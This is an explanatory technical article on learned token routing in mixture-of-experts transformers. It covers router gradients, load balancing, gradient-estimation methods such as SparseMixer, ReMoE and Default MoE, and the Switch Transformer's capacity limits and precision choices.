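# Learned Routing of Tokens in Neural Networks: Switch Transformer, Mixture of Depths and Routing Collapse

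## What a router does inside a transformer

In a neural network with learned routing, each piece of input passes through only part of the network. A small trained layer, the router, scores the available parts for each piece of input, and only the highest-scoring ones run. Routing lets large language models hold far more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than would be practical to use on every word. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to its model card, it uses 104 billion of them on any one piece of text, because each routed layer runs only 16 of its 896 experts, the parallel networks the router chooses from. Without some correction, routers tend to select the same few experts for nearly all input.

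### Tokens, blocks and the residual path

A language model first splits text into tokens, each about a word or part of one, and replaces every token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, each vector has 7,168 numbers, according to *ISER-MoE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each of which changes them a little, and the model uses the final vectors to compute probabilities for the next token. The stack is usually a transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models.

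A transformer block first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. The block then applies a feed-forward network to each token separately. This network multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. Because this step handles each token separately, a designer can give different tokens different feed-forward networks without changing the rest of the block, and most experts are feed-forward networks used in this way.

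Each half of the block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. If x is the incoming vector and f the computation, the outgoing vector is x + f(x), and the x term is the residual path. When f does not run, x passes through unchanged and the next block can still use it. A transformer that skips f therefore loses only one correction to the vector, whereas an ordinary chain of functions would break if one function were missing.

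The matrices start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The model processes some text, and a loss measures how low a probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. A backward pass through the network then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. A parameter that isn't used to process a token gets no gradient from that token, which causes most of the difficulties with routing.

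Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Each weight in a feed-forward matrix requires about two FLOPs per token, one to multiply and one to add. An ordinary network uses every weight on every token, so the computation per token grows with the number of parameters.

### Conditional computation

Conditional computation breaks that link by running only part of the network, chosen based on the input. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives the example that if a picture seems to show a car, only the units that detect vehicles need to be computed.

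In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one expert has about 66 million weights and uses about 132 million FLOPs per token. A layer has 384 such experts, with about 25 billion weights in total, and the router picks six for each token. Running all 384 would take 64 times as much arithmetic. Routing therefore lets a designer add parameters without increasing the compute per token, or keep the same number of parameters and reduce the compute. All the experts still have to be stored in memory, because the router may pick an idle one for the next token.

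The idea of separate experts is older than the goal of saving computation. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a small system to distinguish four vowels spoken by 75 speakers. Each expert could separate classes only with a single straight line, and a gating network, the ancestor of the router, gave every expert a probability for each input. Gradient descent trained the experts and the gating network together. The mixtures reached the target error in about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks of similar size, and both ended up equally accurate. In every run with four or eight experts, the gating network gave all but two or three of them a weight of effectively zero. This did no harm because a few lines could solve the task, but the same behavior wastes many parameters in a model with hundreds of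 experts. The design also did not save any computation, because training computed the error of every expert on every input.

Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, argued for saving computation. Dropout, then a new training technique, switched off units at random; Bengio proposed switching them off "in a learned and optimized way". He based the idea on decision trees, which discard a whole branch of their parameters at every fork, so the time needed to compute an output can grow with only the logarithm of the tree's size. Bengio also foresaw two obstacles. Rarely used parameters would need more data to train, and a gate in the middle of a network has no obvious training signal, since nobody can try every combination of gates to find the best one.

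Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the idea work at scale. They blamed earlier disappointments partly on hardware, because graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster at arithmetic than at branching and need large batches of inputs to run efficiently. So their new layer switched whole feed-forward networks, called experts, on and off, using noisy top-k gating to choose among them. In one experiment, each word used four experts and roughly 8 million multiply-and-add steps, while the total number of experts grew from 4 to 4,096. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, than the model whose four experts were always on. This is good evidence that extra parameters help even when the arithmetic per word stays constant, although the surrounding network was recurrent, a type that transformers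 have since displaced.

The move to transformers came soon after. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) credits it to GShard, a multilingual Google model with more than 600 billion parameters. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) then scaled parameter count on its own, holding FLOPs per example constant.

### One token through eight experts

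Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, uses layers with eight experts, two of which run for each token. After attention, the vector x for one token reaches the point where an ordinary transformer would have its single feed-forward network.

The router holds one vector of weights per expert. It multiplies each vector by x, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives eight logits, one per expert. With vectors of 7,168 numbers, that takes 57,344 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in one expert. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 0.5, −1.0, 1.5, 0, −0.5, 0.3 and −2.0. A softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, producing positive scores that add up to one. Expert 1 gets 0.44, expert 4 gets 0.26, and the other six share the remaining 0.30.

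Selection keeps the two highest, experts 1 and 4. Then comes dispatch: the system gathers all the tokens in the batch that have picked expert 1 and hands them over together, so that the expert can process them in one large matrix multiplication, and it does the same for the other seven. Experts 1 and 4 each compute an output for our token. The system returns both outputs to the token's place in the sequence and combines them, using the scores as gate weights:

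y = x + 0.44 · E₁(x) + 0.26 · E₄(x)

Here E₁ and E₄ are the two feed-forward networks, and the x at the front is the residual path again. Many models first rescale the two gate weights to add up to one, which would make them 0.62 and 0.38. Either way, the layer runs only two of its eight experts for this token, so it does a quarter of the arithmetic that running all eight would take.

The next token goes through the same steps and may be sent to different experts. The next layer has its own router and its own eight experts, so the same token may be routed differently there. Any specialisation among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects in advance. Shazeer and colleagues found that it followed syntax and meaning.

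### Routing around a block

A router can also choose between doing a computation and not doing it. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, put a router in front of a whole block, attention and feed-forward network together. It gives each token a single number r, and only the tokens with the highest numbers enter the block:

selected token: x + r · f(x)
any other token: x

Tokens that skip the block take the residual path and require almost no computation. If half of them skip, the feed-forward computation halves. The part of attention that compares tokens with one another falls to a quarter, because half as many tokens are each compared with half as many others. Tokens that enter the block cannot attend to the skipped tokens in that block.

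A layer of experts normally gives every token the same amount of computation but uses different weights for different tokens. Mixture of depths has one set of weights per block and varies how much computation each token gets, which reduces the average computation per token.

### Experts on many devices

At 4-bit precision, one DeepSeek-V4-Pro expert takes up 37 megabytes. With 384 experts in each of 61 layers, the total is about 870 gigabytes, far more than a single GPU can hold. The usual solution is expert parallelism, in which each device stores some of the experts of every layer (48 of the 384 if there are eight devices) and sends each token to the devices that hold its experts. Attention and the router are small enough for each device to keep its own copy. Shazeer and colleagues already used this method. Pooling the tokens of all devices also gave each expert a batch large enough to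 keep its processor busy.

The arrangement makes the devices depend on one another at every layer, because each sends tokens to the others and cannot continue until the results come back. If one expert is overloaded, its device finishes late and all the others have to wait.

Peng and colleagues measured how much load imbalance between GPUs slows DeepSeek-V4-Pro when it processes prompts. On a mixed workload, the busiest GPU had on average 1.20 times the mean number of token assignments with four GPUs, 1.44 times with eight, and 2.24 times with 24. This increase makes sense because adding GPUs leaves fewer experts on each one, so quiet experts are less likely to offset a busy one. On eight GPUs, a layer took roughly 513 + 1,051·R microseconds, where R is the ratio of the busiest GPU's load to the mean. By this formula, a ratio of 1.44 makes the layer about 30% slower than with perfect balance.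 A ratio of 2 makes it 67% slower, rather than doubling the time, because part of the time is fixed.

The waste is greater while a model is writing its answer, because each step handles few tokens and the load on each GPU varies more by chance. Li, Wang and So (2026), in *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving*, measured the load during this phase for an open model with 128 experts. The mean load per GPU was 42% of the maximum on 16 GPUs and 24% on 64. On 64 GPUs, about three quarters of the GPU time reserved for the experts went unused.

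### Load, MaxVio and the two aims of balance

The load of an expert is the number of tokens it receives in a given batch. The most common summary of how uneven the loads are is MaxVio, short for maximal violation, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, define as

MaxVio = (largest load − mean load) / mean load

If a router sends 1,000 tokens to eight experts, with one expert per token, the mean load is 125 tokens. If the busiest expert receives 250, MaxVio is (250 − 125)/125 = 1.0. MaxVio is zero when the load is perfectly balanced. With two experts per token, there would be 2,000 assignments and a mean load of 250.

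*Function Over Form* (2026) applies the same formula to devices, so a value of 0.1 means the busiest device receives 10% more tokens than the average one. The expert and device values can differ widely. Suppose the eight experts receive 250, 180, 150, 130, 110, 90, 60 and 30 tokens, and each of four devices holds two experts, with the busiest paired with the least busy, the second busiest with the second least busy, and so on. The devices then carry 280, 240, 240 and 240 tokens. MaxVio is still 1.0 across experts, but only 0.12 across devices. The hardware runs at nearly full speed, even though the busiest expert learns from 250 tokens and the least busy from 30.

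Wang and colleagues give two separate reasons for balancing load across experts. Uneven load slows the hardware down, and it leaves some experts with too little training. In the extreme case, called routing collapse, most of a layer's parameters are wasted. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. Peng and colleagues' system copies busy experts onto idle GPUs, and in replayed traffic it removed 98 to 99% of the excess load without changing any routing decisions. It would therefore speed up a collapsed layer without reversing the collapse. MaxVio can also be low when an expert receives no tokens. If seven experts share the 1,000 tokens evenly and the eighth gets none, MaxVio is only 0.14.

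Load can also be balanced across many batches but unbalanced within each one. Suppose there are eight experts, each on its own device, and each of eight successive 1,000-token batches goes entirely to a different expert. MaxVio is zero over all eight batches, since every expert has trained on 1,000 tokens. But it is 7 within each batch, and seven of the eight devices are idle while the other works.

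## How a router scores experts and learns from its choices

The load on each expert depends on the router's scores. The router computes these scores with a single matrix, which is trained along with the rest of the model. Learning good scores is harder than computing them, because each token yields results only for the experts that processed it.

### From logits to gate weights

In a layer with N experts, the router is a matrix W with one row per expert. For a token with vector x, the layer computes:

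z = W x

s = φ(z)

T = the k experts with the highest scores

y = Σ aᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts i in T

The vector z holds the logits, the scoring function φ turns them into positive scores, and aᵢ is the gate weight of expert i. Here y excludes the residual term x. *RouterInterp* (2026) gives the standard form, in which φ is a softmax and each gate weight equals the expert's score, aᵢ = sᵢ.

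The model in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) selects two of 16 experts and divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the two scores. Applying the softmax to only the two selected logits would give the same gate weights, because the common denominator cancels.

DeepSeek-V3 used a sigmoid for φ instead of softmax, and its successor uses the square root of the softplus function. The table applies all three functions to the eight logits from the earlier example, where expert 1 had a logit of 2.0 and expert 4 had 1.5.

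| Scoring function | Formula | Range | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 4 | Rescaled gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | 0 to 1, adding up to 1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)) | 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| Square root of softplus | √ln(1 + exp(zᵢ)) | above 0, no upper limit | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.53 and 0.47 |

All three functions rise with the logit, so they select the same two experts here, but softmax weights expert 1 much more heavily when mixing their outputs. With softmax, raising one logit also lowers every other expert's score, while the other two functions score each expert independently.

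A sigmoid flattens out at high logits. Logits of 6 and 8 give nearly equal scores of 0.998 and 0.9997, and the gradient there is close to zero. The square root of softplus gives 2.45 and 2.83, so it still separates the two experts and has a usable slope. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) announces the switch from sigmoid to this function in one sentence and gives no reason there. The flattening is a plausible motive, especially since the model also adds an expert bias before selection, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation. Even a small bias can reorder scores that are crowded just below 1. But this motive is an inference from the formulas, and showing that the new function routes better would take a controlled comparison.

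### Why the gate weight matters for learning

The selection step itself provides no useful gradient, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the selection switches. For example, if expert 2's logit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the same two experts run. The selection changes only when the logit passes 1.5 and expert 2 replaces expert 4.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024) illustrate the jump in *ReMoE* with two experts and k = 1. A tiny update moves the scores from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), and the gate weights go from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51), so the layer's output switches from the first expert's to the second's. Shazeer and colleagues called such jumps "theoretically scary" but had not found them to be a problem in practice.

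The router can still learn through the gate weight aᵢ. The layer multiplies Eᵢ(x) by aᵢ, which changes smoothly with the logits, so the backward pass can reach W through that multiplication. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, removed the multiplication from a translation model that used one expert per token, so the layer returned Eᵢ(x) unscaled. The model trained clearly worse, and with six experts it also became less stable.

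*Layerwise Recurrent Router for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) points out that a router normally learns from both the language-modelling loss and the load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of experts. Without the gate weight, the router receives a direct gradient only from the load-balancing loss, which favours even loads whether or not the experts suit their tokens.

### The gradient with one expert per token

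The simplest case is a softmax router with k = 1. Write pᵢ for the softmax score of the chosen expert i, so that y = pᵢ Eᵢ(x). Let L be the loss and g its gradient at the layer's output, a vector showing how L would change if each entry of y rose slightly. The chain rule then needs two pieces:

∂L/∂pᵢ = g · Eᵢ(x)

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ (1[i=j] − pⱼ)

The symbol 1[i=j] equals 1 when j is the chosen expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the pieces gives the gradient on the logit of any expert j:

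∂L/∂zⱼ = (g · Eᵢ(x)) pᵢ (1[i=j] − pⱼ)

The dot product g · Eᵢ(x) is negative if a little more of the chosen expert's output would lower the loss, and positive if it would raise the loss. Suppose expert 1 is chosen with p₁ = 0.44 and the dot product is −2. The gradient on expert 1's logit is −2 × 0.44 × 0.56 = −0.49, so gradient descent raises that logit. For expert 4, which was not chosen and has p₄ = 0.26, the gradient is −2 × (−0.44 × 0.26) = +0.23, so its logit falls.

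Expert 4's gradient doesn't depend on E₄(x), so it would be 0.23 whether expert 4 would have handled the token far better than expert 1 or far worse. If the dot product were +2 instead, all the signs would flip. Expert 4's logit would then rise more than any other unchosen expert's because it already had the second-highest score, even though that score is no evidence that expert 4 suits the token.

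The gradient on row j of W is ∂L/∂zⱼ times x, so when an expert helps, its row moves towards the token's vector and the expert will score higher on similar tokens in future.

With several experts per token and no rescaling, the same derivation gives

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ (g · Eⱼ(x) − g · y) if expert j ran

∂L/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ (g · y) if it did not

The router now compares each expert that ran with the mixture as a whole. An expert that did not run still gets an update, but one unrelated to its own output. *VER* (2025), a paper on a routed vision model for robots, reaches the same conclusion and adds that an unselected expert may therefore never get back into the top k, even if it would reduce the loss. Rescaling removes this indirect update because the unselected logits no longer appear in the formula. Scoring each expert separately, with a sigmoid or the square root of softplus, also removes it.

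### Noisy top-k gating and the case of k = 1

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the logits before selection. Their noisy top-k gating computes

H(x)ᵢ = zᵢ + εᵢ · softplus((W_noise x)ᵢ)

G(x) = softmax(KeepTopK(H(x), k))

where each εᵢ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second trained matrix, W_noise, sets the amount of noise for each expert and token, and softplus(u) = ln(1 + exp(u)) keeps that amount positive. KeepTopK leaves the k highest values alone and replaces the rest with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into gate weights of zero.

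If experts 2 and 4 have logits of 0.5 and 1.5, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1, expert 2 outranks expert 4 about 24% of the time. Shazeer and colleagues included the noise to help balance the load. It also occasionally sends tokens to lower-ranked experts, which matters because g · Eⱼ(x) can be measured only when expert j runs.

Their formula applies the softmax after selection, so when k = 1 the router gets no gradient from the task. The softmax of a single logit is always 1, which makes the gate weight constant and its derivative zero. Computing the softmax over all experts and rescaling afterwards has the same problem, since pᵢ / pᵢ = 1. The general equations in Li's survey rescale in this way, so anyone building a layer with one expert per token has to change them. Training might not reveal the mistake, because the balancing loss would still adjust the router.

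Shazeer and colleagues wrote that with k > 1 the gate weights have nonzero derivatives, which is true of their formula. Fedus and colleagues attribute a broader conjecture to them: that a router cannot learn unless it can compare at least two experts. The idea has some appeal. With two selected experts A and B and rescaled gate weights, the gradient on A's logit is

a_A a_B g · (E_A(x) − E_B(x))

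which is a direct comparison of the two outputs. With one expert there is no such comparison. But Fedus and colleagues refuted the conjecture by training large models that used one expert per token. They computed the softmax over all experts and kept pᵢ as the gate weight without rescaling it, so the router could still learn from whether more or less of that one output would have helped.

### Estimating the missing part of the gradient

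Running every expert on every token would supply the missing information but use the computation that routing saves, so researchers have looked for estimates that require less computation.

Liu and colleagues worked out what ordinary training leaves out. They treated the router as drawing expert i with probability pᵢ. If ℓᵢ is the loss when expert i runs, the expected loss is Σ pᵢ ℓᵢ, and by the product rule its gradient has two terms:

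Σ ℓᵢ ∂pᵢ/∂W + Σ pᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂W

The first term moves probability towards experts with lower losses. Computing it exactly would require the loss under every expert, and ordinary training sets it to zero. An older method called REINFORCE can estimate it from a single drawn expert. The estimate is right on average but varies too much between draws to be useful here. The second term is the effect on the loss through the gate weight, which the ordinary backward pass computes.

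SparseMixer subtracts ℓ₀, the loss if the layer's output were zero, from every ℓᵢ. Subtracting the same number from each ℓᵢ leaves the total unchanged because the probabilities always add up to one. SparseMixer then approximates ℓᵢ − ℓ₀ from the slope of the loss, so only the drawn expert has to be run.

If the slope is taken at the expert's full output, the estimate of the missing term has exactly the same form as the term that ordinary training computes. To a first approximation, ordinary training therefore halves the gradient without changing its direction. This may partly explain why top-1 routing can learn without comparing experts, although the argument assumes that experts are drawn at random, and most routers pick the expert with the highest score.

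SparseMixer takes the slope at half the output instead, which is more accurate. It does this only when the drawn expert is not the highest-scoring one, because training mostly on halved outputs would not match use, where outputs are full-sized.

On English-to-German translation, SparseMixer raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 28.17 to 28.72 with two experts and from 27.81 to 28.08 with 16. It also reached the same training loss as ordinary routing in 40 to 50% fewer updates, with no measurable increase in the time per update. However, a model without experts scored 28.33, so the extra parameters in the 16-expert model did not raise the score even with SparseMixer.

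Larger tests went less well. In *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) found that SparseMixer trailed ordinary top-k routing after 24 billion tokens. A later version that Wang, Zhu and Chen tested for 30 billion tokens averaged 38.39% on seven language tasks, against 39.67% for ordinary top-1 routing. Both tests may have been too short to show a benefit. Panda and colleagues cite a report from SparseMixer's developers that it trails top-k for the first 500 billion tokens, probably because of the noise it adds. A benefit that late would matter only in very long training runs.

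### Removing the jump

ReMoE (Wang, Zhu and Chen) replaces the softmax and top-k with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An expert runs if its logit is positive, and that logit is its gate weight. The weight is therefore zero at the point where an expert switches on or off, so the output no longer jumps there.

This rule doesn't fix the number of experts per token, so training adds a penalty on the size of the gate weights. After each step, training multiplies the penalty's coefficient by 1.2 if too many experts are running and divides it by 1.2 if too few are. The coefficient starts at 10⁻⁸, so at first each expert processes more than half of the tokens. This phase and the drop in active experts that follows together last about 100 of the 60,000 training steps.

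ReMoE makes the output continuous, but an expert that is off for a token still learns nothing from it, because a ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. The expert can become active for that token only if other tokens change its row of W, or if changes elsewhere in the network alter the vectors that reach the router. The brief early phase may help here, since nearly all the experts process a wide range of tokens before the router has to use fewer of them. Even so, some experts stayed inactive when Wang, Zhu and Chen left the balancing term out of the penalty.

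With eight experts and an average of one active per token, ReMoE averaged 40.03% on the seven tasks, a modest 0.36 points above ordinary top-1 routing. A model that assigned tokens to experts by a fixed hash rule instead of a learned router reached 38.79%, so learning to route with top-1 added about 0.9 points in this comparison. (DeepSeek-V4 uses a hash rule of this kind in its first few blocks.) A model without experts reached 38.20%. ReMoE's validation loss was also lower in every configuration tested, from 4 to 128 experts, and the gap grew with the number of experts.

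Panda and colleagues could not reproduce ReMoE's benefit on different training text. Their model showed the slow start and the jump in loss at around two billion tokens that ReMoE's designers had described, but the loss never recovered, despite more than 1,000 GPU-hours of attempts. This suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings, although one failed replication does not refute the original results.

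### Stand-in outputs for unchosen experts

Panda and colleagues' own method, Default MoE, addresses the missing outputs directly. It keeps a running average Êⱼ of the outputs that each expert has recently produced. For every token, the layer uses the real outputs of the selected experts and the stored averages of all the others:

y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x) over selected experts + Σ pⱼ Êⱼ over the rest

The gradient on an unchosen expert's logit becomes pⱼ (g · Êⱼ − g · y), which now includes information about expert j. Storing one extra vector per expert adds almost no overhead. In a model with 7.3 billion parameters, training slowed by 0.18%, within the normal variation between measurements.

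However, an expert's stand-in is the same for every token, so it can show that the expert's typical output would have helped but not that the expert suits this particular token. The stand-in also averages the expert's outputs only over tokens that the router sent to it, which may be quite unlike this one.

After 160 billion training tokens, a two-billion-parameter model with eight experts and k = 1 averaged 47.9% on 13 benchmarks with Default MoE and 46.9% with ordinary routing. With 32 smaller experts and k = 4, the scores were 49.5% for Default MoE and 49.4% for ordinary routing, a difference well within the reported error of 0.4 points. This fits the derivation above, in which a router that compares four outputs already has more to learn from than a router with only one. Default MoE also needed 9% fewer tokens to reach a set perplexity.

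Panda and colleagues suggest that rival methods looked weak in their tests because the ordinary router was already strong. They computed its load-balancing loss over the tokens of all devices together, which made it considerably better and left less room for improvement. Part of the gain reported for a new gradient estimate may therefore depend on how well the comparison model balances its load.

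### Tying the router to its experts

In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2026) keep the router's ordinary gradient unchanged and add a new loss. They observe that an expert receives tokens whose vectors resemble its row of W, so the row can stand in for those tokens. Ordinary training already links an expert loosely to its row, because the same tokens update both.

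At each step, their method multiplies every entry of each row by a random factor close to 1, keeping the result nearer to its own row than to any other. It passes these N vectors through the first matrix of all N experts and records the length of each result. Let Mᵢⱼ be the length when vector i goes through expert j. The expert-router coupling loss is

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [max(Mᵢⱼ − αMᵢᵢ, 0) + max(Mⱼᵢ − αMᵢᵢ, 0)]

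The first part penalises any other expert that responds too strongly to vector i, and the second penalises expert i if it responds too strongly to other experts' vectors. A smaller α requires a wider gap, and so more specialised experts.

The number of these short calculations does not depend on the number of tokens. With 64 experts, a layer needs 4,096 of them per step, while a batch of three million tokens with eight experts each requires 24 million full expert runs. Measured overhead was 0.2 to 0.8% during training, and there is none afterward. An earlier design, Autonomy-of-Experts, has every expert start processing each token, then continues with only the experts that respond most strongly. It scored higher in the three-billion-parameter comparison but took 1.6 times as many training hours as ordinary routing.

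In a model with 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, the coupling loss raised scores on all eight reported benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.4 points on the mathematics test MATH to 2.2 on AGI-Eval, a collection of human exam questions. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 63.2 to 64.6.

Two further experiments suggest that the gains come from matching the rows of W to experts. Performance fell sharply when Lv and colleagues removed the random factors, since the experts then adapted to the exact rows instead of to the tokens around them. Pushing the rows further apart without involving the experts helped only a little; they were already nearly at right angles. The loss assumes that an expert that responds strongly to a token is good at handling it, but the length of an intermediate vector is only indirect evidence of that. Stricter matching was also not always better.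 The best α was 1 with 64 experts and 0.5 with 256, and setting it too low reduced accuracy.

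## The Switch Transformer: one expert per token, with a limit on each expert

Fedus and colleagues' Switch Transformer, a family of Google language models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, sends each token to only one expert. Earlier transformers with experts, such as GShard, used two. The Switch Transformer also limits how many tokens each expert can process, and a token skips the layer if its expert is full. Most large models today use neither single-expert routing nor such a limit.

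### What top-1 routing saves

Sending each token to two experts instead of one doubles the expert arithmetic and the network traffic between devices. In Switch-Base, one of the smaller models, a token's vector has 768 numbers of two bytes each, so one trip to an expert and back moves about 3 kilobytes. A second expert raises that to 6 kilobytes for every token in every routed layer. Using one expert per token also saves memory, because each expert needs room for only half as many tokens. The router does almost the same work either way, because it has to score all the experts before it can pick one.

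There were reasons to doubt that one expert per token would be enough. Fedus and colleagues cite 2018 work by Ramachandran and Le, who found that models with many routed layers did better with more experts per token in the lower layers. Li lists two drawbacks of top-1 routing: the layer cannot combine experts, and routing mistakes do more harm.

### Capacity and dropped tokens

Fedus and colleagues trained on TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks. The compiler for a TPU program needs the size of every tensor (array of numbers) before the program runs, but the number of tokens an expert receives depends on the router's choices, which change from batch to batch. GPUs are more flexible, but the standard routine for running many experts at once still needs the same number of tokens for each, as Gale, Narayanan and colleagues explain in *MegaBlocks* (2022).

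The Switch Transformer therefore gives every expert the same fixed number of slots:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With a capacity factor of 1, there are as many slots as tokens, so if the load is uneven, some tokens get no slot. A larger factor adds spare slots. Tokens take slots in batch order. Once an expert is full, any further token routed to it is dropped, which means that the layer adds nothing to the token's vector, and the vector continues along the residual path. If an expert receives fewer tokens than it has slots, the system fills the remaining slots with zeros, and the expert does as much arithmetic on them as on real tokens.

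Suppose a batch has 1,024 tokens, and the router sends 200, 170, 150, 130, 120, 100, 84 and 70 of them to eight experts. The mean is 128 tokens per expert, so a capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 160 slots. The busiest expert has no room for 40 of its tokens, and the next busiest has no room for 10.

| Capacity factor | Slots per expert | Dropped tokens | Empty slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 138 (13%) | 138 of 1,024 (13%) |
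| 1.25 | 160 | 50 (5%) | 306 of 1,280 (24%) |
| 1.5625 | 200 | 0 | 576 of 1,600 (36%) |
| 2.0 | 256 | 0 | 1,024 of 2,048 (50%) |

The smallest capacity factor that drops no tokens is the largest expert load divided by the mean load, which equals 1 + MaxVio. Here MaxVio is 0.5625, so the factor must be at least 1.5625. Since the loads change with every batch, a fixed factor will usually be either too small or wastefully large.

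In practice, the limit is also stricter than it appears from the formula. In the published pseudocode, each processor core applies the limit to its own share of the batch and has its own slots at every expert. A token can therefore fail to get a slot at an expert while slots reserved for another core's tokens are unused.

Fedus and colleagues used a load-balancing loss to spread tokens more evenly across experts. Their models typically dropped less than 1% of tokens, far fewer than in the example, and this share did not depend on the number of experts.

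### Results against top-2 routing and dense models

The main comparison used 32 TPU cores and covered dense models, which have no experts, and models with top-1 (Switch) or top-2 routing. The two dense models came from T5, a 2019 Google model family. The routed models had 128 experts in every other feed-forward layer. All the models learned to fill in missing pieces of web text. The table gives quality as negative log perplexity, so numbers closer to zero are better.

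| Model | Capacity factor | Quality after 100,000 steps | Examples per second | Hours to reach −1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (dense) | none | −1.731 | 1,600 | not reached |
| T5-Large (dense) | none | −1.550 | 470 | 131.1 |
| Top-2 | 2.0 | −1.547 | 840 | 68.7 |
| Switch | 2.0 | −1.554 | 860 | 72.8 |
| Top-2 | 1.25 | −1.559 | 790 | 80.7 |
| Switch | 1.25 | −1.553 | 910 | 65.0 |
| Top-2 | 1.0 | −1.572 | 860 | 80.1 |
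| Switch | 1.0 | −1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |
| Switch, enlarged | 1.0 | −1.534 | 780 | 67.6 |

T5-Base does the same amount of arithmetic per token as the ordinary Switch model. The Switch model was 0.17 to 0.18 better after the same number of steps, although it processed fewer examples per second.

The difference between using one expert and two was much smaller. At a capacity factor of 2.0, the top-2 model had slightly better quality and reached the threshold four hours sooner. At 1.25 and 1.0, the Switch model had better quality and reached the threshold first. Fedus and colleagues also widened the Switch model until it ran at about the speed of the top-2 models, and this version had the best quality per step.

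The speeds depend partly on the software. The top-2 model unexpectedly slowed down when its capacity factor fell from 2.0 to 1.25, although it had less to compute. But even if it had kept its earlier speed of 840 examples per second, the top-2 model with a factor of 1.25 would have needed about 76 hours to reach the threshold, compared with 65 hours for the Switch model.

The capacity formula raises a more serious doubt because it does not include k. If Fedus and colleagues applied it unchanged to the top-2 model, a capacity factor of 1.0 left room for only half of that model's assignments. The nearly equal speeds at 2.0 are consistent with this, because both models would then have processed the same number of slots. In that case, the fairest comparison is between top-2 at 2.0 and Switch at 1.0. Switch still takes less time, 62.8 hours compared with 68.7, but its quality per step is lower.

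The gains over dense models were larger. Switch-Base, with 64 experts, took 60,000 steps to match the performance T5-Base reached in 450,000, and about a seventh of the time. It was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, reached a fixed perplexity four times as fast as T5-XXL, the largest T5, on the same compute budget. When Fedus and colleagues trained on 101 languages at once, the Switch model did better than its dense counterpart in every language.

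The advantage shrank after fine-tuning, further training on a particular task. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, Switch-Base scored 79.5 and T5-Base 75.1, while Switch-Large scored 84.7 and T5-Large 82.7. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, Switch-Base scored 32.8, below T5-Base's 35.5. Switch-C scored 87.7 on a reading test and Switch-XXL 89.6, although the two had similar perplexities. Switch-XXL has only a quarter as many parameters as Switch-C but does far more arithmetic per token, so extra parameters may not fully substitute for arithmetic.

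These ratios measure the gain over dense models from 2019 on the hardware of the time, so they are a poor guide to how much experts would speed up a model trained today.

### Precision, initialisation and dropout

Training is faster in bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. This is a problem for the router because the softmax magnifies rounding errors. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 20, for example, are 0.125 apart, and their exponentials differ by 13%.

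GShard avoided the problem by using 32-bit numbers throughout. Fedus and colleagues used them only inside the router, a method they called selective precision. Each device converts the router's input to 32 bits, computes the scores, and converts the results back to bfloat16 before sending anything to other devices, so the slow network traffic stays in the smaller format.

They tested this early in the training of a 32-expert model. In bfloat16 alone, training diverged, with a quality of −3.780. With 32 bits throughout, quality was −1.718 at 1,160 examples per second. Selective precision reached −1.716 at 1,390 examples per second, the full speed of bfloat16. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) both describe models that still do the router's calculations in 32 bits.

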